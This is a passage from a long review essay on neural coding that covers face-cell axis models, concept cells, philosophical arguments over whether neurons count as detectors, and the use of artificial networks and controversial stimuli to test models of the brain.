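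To find what a cell responded to, the researchers averaged the faces shown, giving more weight to those that produced more spikes. The cell's preferred axis runs from the average face to this spike-triggered average, and its firing rate rose steadily along that axis. Firing depended mostly on shape in the middle patches and mostly on appearance in AM.

A ramp along one line does not rule out an exemplar cell, whose response also rises as faces move along the line towards the exemplar. The two accounts differ in what happens at right angles to the axis. If a cell's response is

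r = c·f + c₀,

where f is the list of 50 face values, c the cell's weights and c₀ a constant, then only the position along c matters. There are 49 independent directions in which the face can change without affecting the response. Chang and Tsao call these directions the cell's null space. An exemplar cell has no such space, because any move away from its exemplar reduces the response.

### A two-dimensional example

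Suppose faces differ only in width, x, and darkness of complexion, y, both measured in standard deviations from the average. An axis cell fires at r = 10 + 5(0.8x + 0.6y) spikes per second. An exemplar cell tuned to face A, at (1.6, 1.2), fires at r = 20·exp(−d²/2) spikes per second, where d is the face's distance from A.

| Face | (x, y) | Axis cell | Exemplar cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | (0, 0) | 10 | 2.7 |
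| A | (1.6, 1.2) | 20 | 20 |
| B | (0.4, 2.8) | 20 | 2.7 |
| C | (2.8, −0.4) | 20 | 2.7 |
| D | (3.2, 2.4) | 30 | 2.7 |

B has a nearly average width and a very dark complexion, while C is very wide and has a nearly average complexion. They look quite different, but the axis cell responds equally to A, B and C. The exemplar cell responds strongly only to A. D is a caricature of A, with every departure from the average doubled. It excites the axis cell more than A does and hardly excites the exemplar cell.

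The axis cell alone cannot identify a face, but it can do so together with a second axis cell that responds with 10 + 5(−0.6x + 0.8y). If both cells fire at 20, the face must lie 2 units along each axis, at 2·(0.8, 0.6) + 2·(−0.6, 0.8) = (0.4, 2.8), which is face B. Without noise, fifty suitable cells would identify a point in a 50-dimensional space in the same way.

### What the recordings showed

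The AM cells' tuning was almost flat at right angles to their axes. Chang and Tsao simulated exemplar cells with the same amount of noise, and their tuning was clearly bell-shaped. In a stricter test, they worked out a cell's axis while still recording from it, then made 144 new faces that varied along the axis and at right angles to it, and showed them to the monkey. In the 22 cells tested, the response varied only 8.5 percent as much at right angles to the axis as along it.

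They also fitted both models to the responses to 1,900 faces and used them to predict the responses to another 100. The axis model explained 57 percent of the variance and the exemplar model 42 percent. Noise limited any model to about 71 percent. The exemplar model probably did this well because random faces in 50 dimensions nearly all lie at a similar distance from the average. If the dimensions are independent and equally scaled, and the exemplar is at a typical distance, then a face's squared distance from the exemplar and its position along the axis have a correlation of about 0.8 in magnitude. The test with custom-made faces is better evidence because it avoids this problem.

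Chang and Tsao reconstructed faces from the population's responses by fitting a linear rule from firing rates to the values describing each face. They fitted the rule on 1,999 of the faces and applied it to the one left out, and the reconstructions looked much like the originals. With all 205 cells, they could use the decoded values to pick the right face from 40 about 75 percent of the time, compared with 2.5 percent by guessing. They computed the rule themselves from cells recorded at different times, so the result shows what information the cells carry but not how the brain uses it.

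The cells in AM that had seemed to fire for only a few people turned out to be axis cells with a steep threshold. Suppose a cell fires only for faces more than two standard deviations out along its axis. About 2.3 percent of faces lie that far out, or 46 of the 2,000, so the cell would respond to almost none of the faces in a small test set. The faces that did excite it could look very different from one another, like B and C in the example. Chang and Tsao found that sparsely firing cells did respond to very different faces, which is hard to explain if the cells store individuals.

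Rossion and Taubert (2017) objected in a commentary that this refutes a position nobody held, the idea of a "grandmother cell" that fires for one person alone. Physiologists had long reported that the responses of many IT cells together distinguish individual faces. The objection is fair about grandmother cells, but exemplar models also include codes in which many cells have broad, overlapping tuning, and researchers had used such models to explain both face recognition and the AM cells. The flat tuning is evidence against these models too.

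Researchers also disagree about what the axes measure. Most of Chang and Tsao's dimensions change several parts of the face at once. *Local features drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches* (2022) exchanged the eyes, mouth, head and body between individuals in realistic pictures of macaques. The neurons' responses depended mainly on single parts, with little sign that particular combinations mattered. This result is compatible with an axis code, because a weighted sum has no special response to combinations either. But it suggests that a typical cell's weights are concentrated on one part, such as the eyes, in which case the term "face cell" would overstate how much of the face the cell encodes.

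### A map of objects

Faces are unusually easy to describe with a common set of numbers because they all have the same parts in the same arrangement. To get a description that also covers other objects, Bao, She and colleagues (2020), in *A map of object space in primate inferotemporal cortex*, passed pictures through an artificial network trained to label photographs and applied principal component analysis to the activations of its units. The first two components roughly separated animate from inanimate objects and stubby objects from spiky ones.

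Faces fall in the stubby, animate quadrant of this space and bodies in the spiky, animate one. A region of IT that had no known speciality responded to spiky, inanimate objects. According to Caltech Magazine's *Object Lesson*, no known brain region matched the remaining quadrant, which contains stubby, inanimate things such as radios and cups. Bao and colleagues then looked for one and found it. This successful prediction is the best reason to take the map seriously, since a researcher can always find some components that fit regions already known.

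On this account, face patches are the part of a general map of objects that covers stubby, animate-looking things. A face cell's axis in object space points towards faces, and the cell's response to a clock or an apple depends on how far the object lies along it.

### A code that changes after 100 milliseconds

If a face cell applies one rule to everything, its axis should be the same whether researchers estimate it from faces or from other objects. Shi and colleagues tested this in three macaques, using 60 dimensions from a late layer of AlexNet, a network trained to label photographs. The axes estimated from objects nearly all pointed towards the faces, with a standard deviation of 37 degrees in the plane of the first two components. The axes of the same cells estimated from faces pointed in many directions, with a standard deviation of 82 degrees. A cell's responses to faces did not help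 predict its responses to objects, or vice versa.

The explanation was that the face axis changed during the response. The two axes agreed between about 50 and 100 milliseconds after a picture appeared. Then, in less than 20 milliseconds, the face axis changed, while the axis for other objects stayed the same throughout. In 62 percent of the cells in the middle patch, the face axis reversed in the first two dimensions, so the faces that had produced the strongest responses along those dimensions now produced the weakest. The cells also began to respond to finer facial features.

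Shi and colleagues interpret the early phase as detecting a face and the late phase as distinguishing between faces. Reconstructions from many cells identified faces better when they used late responses rather than early ones, and a rule fitted to one phase failed completely on the other. *The code for facial identity in the primate brain* averaged responses from 50 to 300 milliseconds, so the axes it found probably blend the two phases.

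In these findings, a high firing rate did not always mean that a face was present. Pictures of animal bodies without visible faces excited the cells more than some real faces did, but did not trigger the switch. Some degraded pictures of faces triggered it despite producing weak responses. The change in the population's activity therefore shows more clearly than a cell's firing rate whether the patch is processing something as a face. *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* (2024) reports that familiar faces also produce a late change in the axis code.

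### Is "face" the right label?

A neuron can separate faces from other things without carrying any information about what a face is. Kreiman illustrated the general point by training a small network to sort photographs into six categories, including sports cars, roses and fire ants. It sorted 78 percent of them correctly, and its output units became selective for their categories, though it had no information about the categories beyond the pictures and their labels. He argues that a representation of meaning should put a tennis ball closer to a racquet than to a lemon, even though the ball looks more like the lemon.

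Carlos Ponce and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network Reveals Coding Principles and Neuronal Preferences*, used the responses of neurons in IT to search for the images that excited those neurons most. A network turned lists of numbers into pictures. The researchers showed the pictures to a monkey, kept the lists whose pictures produced the most spikes, mixed and slightly altered them, and repeated this for many generations. The final images often excited the neurons more than any natural photograph in the test set. Some contained parts that resembled faces, and others had shapes and colours with no obvious name.

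Alexandra Bardon and colleagues (2022), in *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features*, applied the method to face cells and asked people how face-like the evolved images looked. People rated them as clearly different from real faces and only slightly more face-like than images evolved for other neurons. Natural pictures that people found more face-like also made the cells fire more. This relationship did not hold for the evolved images, which produced strong responses despite their low ratings. Bardon and colleagues concluded that visual features describe the cells better than the category "face" does.

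In *The neural code for "face cells" is not face-specific*, Kasper Vinken and colleagues (2023) examined face cells' weak responses to objects, which most studies had ignored. They could predict how strongly a cell would prefer faces using only its responses to non-face objects. Features from a network trained on general objects explained this relationship better than features from a network trained to recognise faces. They therefore favour describing a face cell by its direction in a general object space.

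The evolved images are weaker evidence against the label than they seem. A cell with ramp tuning has no best face, and in the two-dimensional example the caricature D excites the axis cell more than any ordinary face. A search that can leave the range of real faces should find images that excite the cell even more. The ratings add some evidence against the label, because they show that pictures don't look more like faces to people in the direction in which firing increases. But a person's unhurried judgement about a strange picture may differ from what a monkey sees in a fraction of a second.

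Shi and colleagues challenge Vinken's results more directly. They agree that the early response follows a general object code, but found a code specific to faces after the switch. The face and object axes might have differed only because a rule fitted to one kind of picture fails on another. To check, they ran the same analysis on AlexNet units, which have a single axis by construction, and the two axes were correlated, as expected. The switch is a better test of the label than total firing. Human and monkey faces triggered it reliably, dog faces less consistently, and objects that only look like faces more weakly.

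Face cells can also respond to the context in which a face usually appears. *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face* (2020) reports on cells in two monkeys that responded, on average, more than four times as strongly to faces as to other objects. These cells also fired when their receptive field contained no face but covered a place where a face would normally be, such as above a body. This counts against the idea that they respond only to facial features. A neuron that responds to what usually accompanies a face is closer to one that signals a recurring kind of situation, although the situation here was purely visual because the monkeys only looked at pictures.

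### Stimulating and silencing face cells

Arash Afraz, Roozbeh Kiani and Hossein Esteky (2006), in *Microstimulation of inferotemporal cortex influences face categorization*, trained monkeys to report whether a noisy picture showed a face. When the researchers passed a small current through sites with many face-selective neurons, the monkeys reported a face more often. This is good evidence that the brain uses the signal from these neurons. Pohl and colleagues use a similar result with motion-sensitive neurons as their standard example.

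In *The effect of face patch microstimulation on perception of faces and objects* (2017), Sebastian Moeller and colleagues had monkeys judge whether two pictures shown in succession were the same. Stimulating the centre of a face patch strongly disrupted their judgements about faces. It had no effect on judgements about many other objects, but it did affect judgements about some, including apples and cartoon houses. A few of the affected objects did not normally activate the patch. The results are consistent with the patch contributing to the perception of face-like shapes, mainly faces.

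People can describe what stimulation does to them. In *Electrical Stimulation of Human Fusiform Face-Selective Regions Distorts Face Perception*, Josef Parvizi and colleagues (2012) stimulated face-selective sites in a patient with epilepsy. He reported that the face of the person in front of him changed into somebody else's while the rest of the scene stayed much the same. In *Facephenes and rainbows*, Gerwin Schalk and colleagues (2017) describe a patient who, during stimulation, saw parts of a face appear on objects such as a box and a ball. The current excites a very large number of cells together, along with fibres passing through, so these reports are better evidence about the role of a region than about what any one cell encodes. Still, the fact that stimulation can make a person see a face on a box is strong evidence that activity in the region contributes to seeing faces.

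Silencing the cells also affects behaviour. In *Inactivation of face-selective neurons alters eye movements when free viewing faces* (2024), researchers injected a drug into the middle face patch on one side of the brain and let monkeys look freely at natural scenes. The monkeys still found the faces, but they neglected the eye on the side of the face opposite the injection. The patch evidently helps guide where a monkey looks within a face, so its signals have a role in action. But a purely visual signal about the position of an eye could play the same role.

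### Concept cells

The hippocampus and neighbouring structures of the medial temporal lobe receive signals from IT and are important for memory. Surgeons sometimes place electrodes there in patients with epilepsy to find where seizures begin, and some of these patients have let researchers record from single neurons. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (2005), Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported a unit that fired for varied photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston and hardly at all for other people. Another fired for photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her masked as Catwoman and her written name. A face and a string of letters share no visual feature, so the unit responded to something more abstract than appearance. Researchers now call such neurons concept cells.

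Cells that respond to one person across pictures and words revived the idea of the grandmother cell. Roy (2017), in *The Theory of Localist Representation and of a Purely Abstract Cognitive System*, defends the idea by distinguishing two kinds of code. In a localist code, a single neuron's activity has meaning on its own, whereas in a distributed code, it can't be interpreted without knowing what other neurons are doing. Roy counts these cells as evidence for a localist code, but his definition also includes cells that respond to several things. Even Chang and Tsao's axis cells would qualify as localist in one sense, because each cell's firing rate on its own indicates a position along an axis, although it does not identify a person.

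The evidence that a concept cell responds to only one person depends on how many things the researchers tested. Quian Quiroga and colleagues recorded 993 units, of which 132 responded to at least one picture, and a typical session used about 90 pictures. Suppose a cell responds to one in every 200 of the things a person knows, and the pictures show 90 different things chosen at random. The chance that the cell responds to none of them is 0.995⁹⁰, or about 64 percent. The chance that it responds to exactly one is 90 × 0.005 × 0.995⁸⁹, or about 29 percent. The remaining 7 or 8 percent of such cells respond to two or more. So roughly four in five of the cells that respond appear to respond to only one thing. If the person knows 20,000 people, places and objects, each of these cells actually responds to about 100 of them.

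True grandmother cells would be much harder to find. If each cell responded to only one of 20,000 things, and a session showed 90 of them, 993 cells should yield four or five responses, far fewer than the 132 observed. This comparison overstates the case somewhat, because the researchers chose famous people and subjects that interested the patient, which may excite more cells than average. In *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, Stephen Waydo and colleagues (2006) analyzed this more fully and estimated that a cell responds to about half a percent of stimuli. The true figure could be lower, since an electrode cannot detect a cell that never fires during the session.

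Some cells in this region depend on appearance more than the Halle Berry unit does. In *Nature Human Behaviour*, Cao and colleagues (2025) found neurons in the human amygdala and hippocampus that responded to several people whose faces lay close together in the feature space of a face-recognition network. The region of that space a neuron responded to also predicted its response to new faces, whether or not the person was familiar. This is bump tuning to a cluster of similar-looking faces, so the axis code does not extend unchanged from IT to the structures that receive its output.

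If concept cells signalled whole situations, their response to a person should depend on what else was going on. Place cells in rats give some reason to expect this, since they often change their firing when the animal's surroundings change. Hernan Rey and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses in the medial temporal lobe*, taught patients two different stories involving the same person or place. Of the neurons that responded to the person or place, 97 percent responded the same way in both stories while the patients were learning them, and all did so during recall.

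The task can still affect whether a concept cell fires. Marcel Bausch and colleagues (2021), in *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations between concepts*, asked patients to compare two pictures shown one after the other. Of 61 concept cells, 33 also responded, after a delay, to a picture that did not normally activate them, but only when the patient had to compare it with the person or thing that did. Together with the story experiment, this suggests that a concept cell signals a particular person or thing the patient is thinking about, whether or not it is in view, and mostly regardless of the events around it.

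## When does selective firing justify calling a neuron a detector?

Physiologists named edge detectors, bug perceivers and face cells after the things that made them fire. Anyone who uses these names infers that a cell represents X from the fact that it fires when X is present. Several philosophers and neuroscientists argue that a tuning curve cannot justify this inference, and some think that nothing can justify it.

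### Being caused by something and standing for it

The philosopher Fred Dretske gave a well-known defence of the step in 1988. Salay (2011), in *Why Neurons Cannot be Detectors*, sets out his three conditions. An internal state X is a detector of Y if:

1. X is present when Y is present, and absent when Y is absent.
2. The match is lawful and not a coincidence, because Y causes X or is a necessary part of its cause.
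3. The function of X within the larger system is to carry information about Y.

Many things meet the first two conditions without representing anything. Lightning cannot occur without a large electrical field, but it does not represent the field. The third condition excludes such cases by requiring a function, which Dretske held that learning or natural selection can give to a state. His example is a kind of bacterium that lives in water without oxygen. It contains magnetosomes, iron deposits that line up with magnetic north, and in its habitat that direction leads to deeper water with less oxygen. On Dretske's account, the magnetosomes became detectors of oxygen-free water because natural selection connected them to the machinery that steers the bacterium.

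William Ramsey, another philosopher, objected in 2003 that this assumes too much. Selection favoured the connection because it takes the bacteria to the right water, but that does not show that the magnetosomes inform the bacterium about the water. For Ramsey, information is only what somebody could learn about one thing from another, and it is everywhere. If A is longer than B and B is longer than C, the length of A sets a limit on the length of C, even if the three objects have never affected one another. Salay adds the case of salt that starts to dissolve when water falls on it. An observer could infer from the salt that a liquid is present, but the salt dissolves whether or not anyone does. Ramsey therefore treats a magnetosome as a link in a chain of causes. The frog's convexity fibres could be links of the same kind, even if their signals lead to a strike at a fly.

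A defender of Dretske can answer without treating information as something extra. If magnetic north had led up to the surface, the same connection would have killed the bacteria. The connection therefore exists partly because north matches the direction of oxygen-free water, and this may be all that the third condition requires. Ramsey could accept this and still say that being selected for its reliability doesn't make the link anything more than reliable.

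Some neurons have a better claim to be called detectors than magnetosomes do, because they also fire when the thing they respond to is absent. Place cells become active before a rat runs along a path and again afterwards, and concept cells fire when a patient recalls someone who is not in view. A simple relay from stimulus to muscle could not do this. This argument does not support calling early visual cells detectors, at least in experiments where an anaesthetised animal faces a screen.

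### Can a part of the brain detect anything?

Salay goes further than Ramsey and argues that no account could justify calling a neuron a detector. She compares "detector" to "worker ant", a term that applies to an ant only because of its role in a colony. Similarly, a magnetised rod that attracts metal is a metal detector only where someone uses it as one. She also compares the neuron to a car's engine. The car needs the engine to accelerate, but it is the car that accelerates. She thinks detection likewise belongs to an animal in its surroundings, not to the animal's parts.

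Salay argues that it is circular to call a neuron a detector because the rest of the brain uses its firing, much as a person uses the rod. On Salay's view, a system that can use information must already be able to represent things, and the neurons were supposed to explain how the brain does that.

Whether the account is circular depends on what "use" means. If it means understanding, Salay is right that it is. If it means only that later cells respond to the firing in ways that suit Y being present, the circle is gone, but Ramsey can again object that this is just a chain of causes. The two objections are stronger together because avoiding one tends to lead to the other.

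One middle position is to call a neuron a detector only if its firing can be a mistake. A frog that leaps at a moving pellet has made a mistake because the circuit's function is to catch food, whereas salt has no function that it could fail to perform by dissolving. Calling a fibre's firing a false alarm therefore requires a function, but it doesn't require anything in the frog to understand the signal. The circularity also matters only to someone who wants neurons to explain how representation is possible at all. A physiologist who wants to know how frogs find flies can call a fibre a detector in the same sense as a smoke detector.

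### One firing rate, several causes

Romain Brette, a neuroscientist, objects to the whole idea of a neural code. Brette (2018), in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?*, argues that what a neuron appears to encode depends on details of the experiment that its spikes do not carry. Contrast and orientation provide a simple example. Suppose a neuron fires at

r₁ = 60 · c · 2^(−(θ/20)²)

spikes per second, where c is the contrast of a bar, from 0 to 1, and θ is its tilt in degrees. An experimenter who keeps the contrast at 1 and varies the tilt gets a bell-shaped curve, on which 30 spikes per second means a tilt of 20 degrees in one direction or the other. If the contrast is 0.5 throughout, the same rate means no tilt at all. If the tilt stays at zero and only the contrast varies, 30 spikes per second means a contrast of 0.5. All three readings are correct, but nothing in the spikes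 indicates which one applies.

Varying the contrast reduces the information that the firing rate provides about the tilt. Suppose the tilt is equally likely to be 0 or 20 degrees. With the contrast fixed at 1, the neuron fires at 60 or 30 spikes per second, depending on the tilt, so its rate provides the full bit of information about the tilt. If the contrast is also equally likely to be 1 or 0.5, half of all trials produce 30 spikes per second, which is compatible with either tilt, so the information falls to half a bit.

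A second neuron can help, as in any population code. Suppose its tuning curve has the same shape but peaks at a tilt of 20 degrees, so that r₂ = 60 · c · 2^(−((θ−20)/20)²).

| Tilt | Contrast | r₁ | r₂ | r₁/r₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 60 | 30 | 2 |
| 20° | 1 | 30 | 60 | 0.5 |
| 0° | 0.5 | 30 | 15 | 2 |
| 20° | 0.5 | 15 | 30 | 0.5 |

Contrast cancels out of the ratio, and log₂(r₁/r₂) = 1 − θ/10, so the two rates together give the tilt at any contrast above zero. Sidney Lehky and Anne Sereno made a general argument of this kind in their commentary on Brette's article, proposing that the code lies in the responses of whole populations and the relations between those responses.

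In *Neural coding*, Brette (2019) replies to the commentators that it is the observer who notices such relations. One firing rate is twice the other, but the two rates don't represent that ratio. This point is fair unless some later cell responds to the ratio, which would have to be tested by experiment.

The ratio also gives the correct tilt only under certain unstated conditions. Many sensory neurons adapt: their firing rate falls while the stimulus stays the same. If adaptation halves r₁, the formula gives a tilt 10 degrees too high. An observer who knows about the adaptation can correct for it, but Brette points out that the brain has no separate access to the stimulus that would let it do the same. People misjudge the tilt of a line after staring at tilted lines for a while, as one would expect if later stages of processing still applied the old rule to adapted cells. This error is therefore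 some evidence that the brain relies on the code.

### Does a code need a reader?

Brette's other main argument is about meaning. Morse code is useful only to someone who knows which letter each signal stands for. In their commentary, Mirski and Bickhard say any encoding needs an interpreter who already knows both the signals and what they stand for. A brain that is still learning about the world has no such interpreter, and putting one inside the head raises the same question about what that interpreter knows. Brette concludes that perception has to build its knowledge from relations between sensory signals and actions, which is close to the sensorimotor account.

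The genetic code suggests a way to stop this regress. Bjorn Merker, another commentator, cites it as a proper code because nucleotide triplets correspond to amino acids by a rule that could have been different. The molecules that translate the triplets respond in the right way without knowing anything, and a reader of neural firing might need to do no more than that.

But then "reading" is another word for what the later neurons do, and Brette would rather describe that directly. In the stretch reflex, his example, a sensory neuron fires when a muscle stretches and excites a motor neuron that makes the muscle contract. He argues that to understand the reflex, one has to show that this loop of neurons and muscle settles at a stable length, and that it adds nothing to say that one cell encodes the stretch and the next subtracts it from a target. For a circuit this simple, the two sides disagree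 mainly about vocabulary.

Simon Schultz and Giuseppe Gava defend a modest definition of the neural code as the set of rules by which events in the world map onto neural activity. Heart cells also produce electrical spikes, and do so faster when a person runs faster, but Schultz and Gava do not accept that these cells encode running speed. Brette replies that their definition gives no reason to exclude heart cells. He also says he is not against representation in general. A cat can hear a click lasting a ten-thousandth of a second and then turn its eyes to the source, so its behaviour depends on the position of something that is no longer making a sound. Brette accepts that explaining this requires representation, but not that the representation is a code in the firing of neurons.

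Chloé Huetz and colleagues pointed to interventions, noting that electrical stimulation of the auditory nerve makes people hear sounds. Brette accepts that neural activity has effects but questions whether those effects explain how a system works. He gives the example of an office car park with ten spaces for twelve employees. Employees who arrive early always find a space, and a late employee who starts arriving earlier finds one too. Observation and intervention both suggest that late arrival causes the problem, so the boss tells everyone to get up earlier, but two people will still be left without a space.

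The example shows that results from changing one part of a system may not hold when all the parts change. It is a weaker objection to interventions in general, because an experiment that moved all twelve arrival times would reveal the boss's error. The equivalent brain experiments, which change the activity of many neurons together in various combinations, are much harder to do.

Brette's best evidence that talk of codes can mislead research comes from studies of hearing. Many mammals locate high-pitched sounds by comparing their loudness at the two ears. Cells in the lateral superior olive, in the brainstem, seemed to encode this difference because their firing rates varied steadily with it. In 2018 Tom Franken, Philip Joris and Philip Smith found that experimenters had mistakenly been recording from local interneurons. Researchers had missed the principal cells, which send signals to other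 areas and fire only briefly in response to a sound from one side. The interneurons had the tuning curves that the theory required, which may be why the mistake lasted for decades. Checking where a cell's axon goes, as deCharms and Zador's criterion requires, would have helped reveal the mistake.

### Sensors that report what matters to the animal

Even a cell whose output clearly matters may not signal the property that an experimenter would name. The philosopher Kathleen Akins argued in 1996 that temperature receptors in the skin are poor thermometers. When the skin warms up, a warmth receptor fires much faster, then slows to a rate only slightly above its starting point. When the warmth ends, it stops firing, then gradually returns to its usual rate. Its firing therefore depends on recent changes as well as on the temperature. Similarly, if someone keeps one hand in hot water and the other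 in cold, then puts both in lukewarm water, the water feels warmer to the hand that was in the cold.

Akins called such sensors narcissistic, because they respond to how the world affects the animal. An animal that touches something hot needs to let go at once, and a signal of sudden warming serves this purpose better than an accurate temperature reading that other circuits would have to interpret. She concluded that such sensory systems do not represent the world at all.

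That conclusion is stronger than her evidence. The receptor could represent something like "getting too warm for me", which is a relation between the animal and the object. On this reading, the receptor is still a detector, but its label has to mention the animal. This matters for the choice between feature detectors and sensorimotor clusters because experimenters usually choose labels from the stimulus properties they control.

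### What do researchers mean by "represent"?

Scientists might have a settled criterion that philosophers have failed to put into words. Vilarroya (2017), in *Neural Representation. A Survey-Based Analysis of the Notion*, asked researchers how they use the term "neural representation". Favela and Machery (2023), in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, gave researchers short accounts of invented findings and asked how they would describe the findings. Favela and Machery sent 14,338 emails, many of which university servers blocked, and also advertised the survey online. A total of 736 neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers completed it, but Favela and Machery excluded some of them.

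Participants rated six descriptions on a scale from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree). The descriptions were that the brain's activity represents the stimulus, carries information about it, is about it, responds to it, processes it or identifies it. Four experiments tested different features that might affect the ratings.

| What might matter | What participants read |
|---|---|
| Scale | Either a single neuron or a whole brain area responds to faces |
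| Selectivity | The area responds only to faces, or to houses as well |
| Use | The area's response merely matches the presence of faces, or the area also belongs to a wider network |
| Error | An area that responds to faces responds once to a house |

Answers differed little between disciplines. Participants were more willing to use causal descriptions, such as "responds to", than to say that the activity represents the stimulus. Richmond (2023) notes in a commentary that answers about causal descriptions lay near the ends of the scale, while those about representation gathered in the middle. Favela and Machery interpret this as uncertainty about what counts as a representation, and suggest that scientists should reform or abandon the concept.

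Richmond accepts that the participants were unsure but does not accept the recommendation. A concept can be useful in science without sorting things into those that fall under it and those that don't. Engineers use fluid mechanics to model traffic, but would presumably give odd answers if a survey asked them whether traffic is a fluid. To find out whether "representation" is useful, one would have to test what researchers can predict or explain with it. A careful physiologist might also choose an answer in the middle because a short story about faces and houses provides too little evidence, which would suggest that her criterion is demanding rather than vague.

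### Place cells in a network that only recognises objects

Researchers can use artificial networks to test how much selectivity appears in a system that nobody designed or trained for the task. In *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, Luo, Mok and Love (2024) used networks trained to recognise objects in photographs. They built a virtual laboratory and took pictures of it from 289 positions on a square grid, facing 24 directions at each position. They then passed every picture through a network without changing its weights and recorded the activations of its units.

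Many units met standard criteria for place cells, head-direction cells (which fire when an animal faces a certain way) or border cells (which fire near a wall), all of which are found in and around the hippocampus. Most units showed a mixture of these properties. Luo and colleagues then fitted linear rules that estimated position, direction and distance to the nearest wall from the units' activations. The rules worked well on views from positions they had not been fitted to, and they did better than chance even when the network's weights were random.

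To test whether the place-like units mattered, the researchers removed those that scored highest on the criteria and fitted a new rule to the rest. The position estimates became only slightly less accurate, much as they did when the same number of units was removed at random. Removing the units with the largest weights in the original rule reduced accuracy more, but some information about position remained even after many of them were removed.

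The units in the random networks had no function, so a unit can pass a test for place selectivity without having the function of signalling place. This supports Ramsey's objection with an actual case. The removals show less because Luo and colleagues fitted a new rule each time. They showed that information about position was widespread, but not that a circuit already relying on the place-like units could do without them. For example, suppose two units both have an activation equal to the position x, and a rule reads only the first. Removing that unit ruins the rule, but a new rule can read x from the second.

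The three reviewers whose reports *eLife* published with *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition* had further doubts about the comparison with brains. One noted that place cells and head-direction cells keep working in the dark, when a purely visual network would have no input. Another wrote that most of the selective units depended on the direction of view, unlike many place cells. When an experimenter moves a landmark, the preferred directions of real head-direction cells also rotate together, even in cells tuned to directions facing away from it. Separate responses to visual features would not explain this. The same reviewer pointed out that estimating a position is not navigation, and that the case for place cells rests on interventions as well as tuning.

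Luo and colleagues replied that they were offering a baseline, not a model of the brain. They argued that anyone who claims a special role for a new type of cell should first show that its selectivity exceeds what an unrelated network produces. That is reasonable, but it does not justify the word "superfluousness" in their title, since they had not compared the networks with recordings from animals.

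### Stimuli that make models disagree

A label can also fit all the existing data for the wrong reason. In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) imagine a network that learns to tell pets from wild animals. Owners tend to photograph their pets with phones, while professionals photograph wild animals with better cameras. A network that relied on traces of the camera in the image would give the right answers on ordinary photographs, and a unit inside it might look like a pet detector. Testing the unit on more photographs of the same kind would not expose the mistake.

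Golan and colleagues therefore create images about which two models disagree. For models A and B that recognise handwritten digits, they score an image x by

C(x) = min{p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7)},

where p_A(7) is the probability that model A assigns to the presence of a 7 in x, and likewise for the others. The score is high only if A is confident of a 7 and not a 3, while B is confident of the opposite. If A gives 0.9 for a 7 and 0.05 for a 3, and B gives 0.85 for a 3 and 0.2 for a 7, the score is min{0.9, 0.95, 0.85, 0.8} = 0.8. The search starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step to raise the score. The researchers kept images that scored at least 0.75. Whatever people see in such an image, at least one of the models must be wrong about it.

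Researchers compared nine models of digit recognition, which form 36 pairs, and showed 30 people 20 images for each pair along with 100 ordinary digits. The participants rated how likely each digit was to be present. A generative model, which learns what images of each digit look like and determines which digit could have produced the image, predicted their ratings best. Models that learn only to attach labels to images did worse. When two of these disagreed, the image often looked meaningless to people, which was evidence against both models. No model fully explained the ratings.

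In August 2026 Tal Golan, Heiko Schütt and Nikolaus Kriegeskorte reviewed this approach in *Making models disagree to learn how brains compute*. Network models are so flexible that very different ones can seem to fit the same data equally well, according to Kriegeskorte Lab's *New Publication* (2026). Kriegeskorte said in an interview for the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* that his group usually finds that all current models are wrong, though some less so than others. He added that the method can also be used for other senses and other brain processes.

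The same logic applies to a single neuron. Chang and Tsao used a version of it when they made faces that differed at right angles to a cell's axis, where the axis and exemplar models predict different responses. Such a test gives the cell a real chance to fail, which showing it another ordinary face does not. The test shows only what makes the cell fire, so it cannot answer Ramsey's question about whether the cell stands for anything. It also requires models instead of verbal labels, as Kreiman recommended. Distinguishing a feature detector from a sensorimotor cluster would require models that include the animal's actions as inputs and an experiment that varies both what the animal does and what it sees.

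## What would it be for a neuron to encode a sensorimotor cluster?

Several authors discussed below have proposed parts of the sensorimotor cluster account, but none states all of it. Most argue that action matters to what neurons do but make no claim about clusters. Testing the full claim requires a definition of a cluster, an explanation of how a neuron becomes tuned to one, and a prediction that neural recordings could show to be false.

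### Theories that start from action

In 2001 the psychologist Kevin O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë argued in *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness* that seeing is a kind of skill. Sensory input changes in regular ways when a perceiver moves. The image of a wall expands as one walks towards it, and turning the head changes how loud a sound is at each ear. O'Regan and Noë called these regularities sensorimotor contingencies, and argued that seeing something means using a practical grasp of them. Their theory is about the whole perceiver, not about what single neurons signal.

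The neuroscientist György Buzsáki presents a related idea in *The Brain from Inside Out* (2019). He argues that the brain produces many activity patterns by itself, and that a pattern gains meaning when it leads to an action and the animal senses the result. He therefore objects to the usual method of presenting a stimulus and looking for neurons whose firing matches it. His argument does not depend on clusters.

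Paul Cisek, another neuroscientist, distinguishes two problems that a moving animal faces in *Cortical mechanisms of action selection* (2007). It must choose between possible actions and work out the details of each. His "affordance competition hypothesis" is that the brain does both at once. (Affordances are the opportunities for action that an animal's surroundings offer.) Populations of neurons in the parietal and frontal cortex represent several possible movements at the same time, each as a peak of activity, and the peaks compete until one movement wins.

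In *Neural Mechanisms for Interacting with a World Full of Action Choices*, Cisek and Kalaska (2010) review recordings that fit this idea. When a monkey sees a target but does not yet know whether to look at it or reach for it, neurons start firing in both a parietal area that guides the eyes and one that guides the arm. Once the monkey knows which movement to make, activity becomes stronger in the corresponding area. Cisek and Kalaska call such representations pragmatic, meaning that they are adapted to produce good control rather than to describe the world accurately.

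There is also some behavioural evidence for competition between movement plans. In *Computational mechanism underlying switching of motor actions* (2025), people who had to choose between two targets took longer to start a reach than when there was only one, but were better at stopping it. The slower start is weak evidence for competition, because it would also occur if the brain first chose a target and then planned the movement. The easier stopping fits better with the idea that each competing plan is only weakly active.

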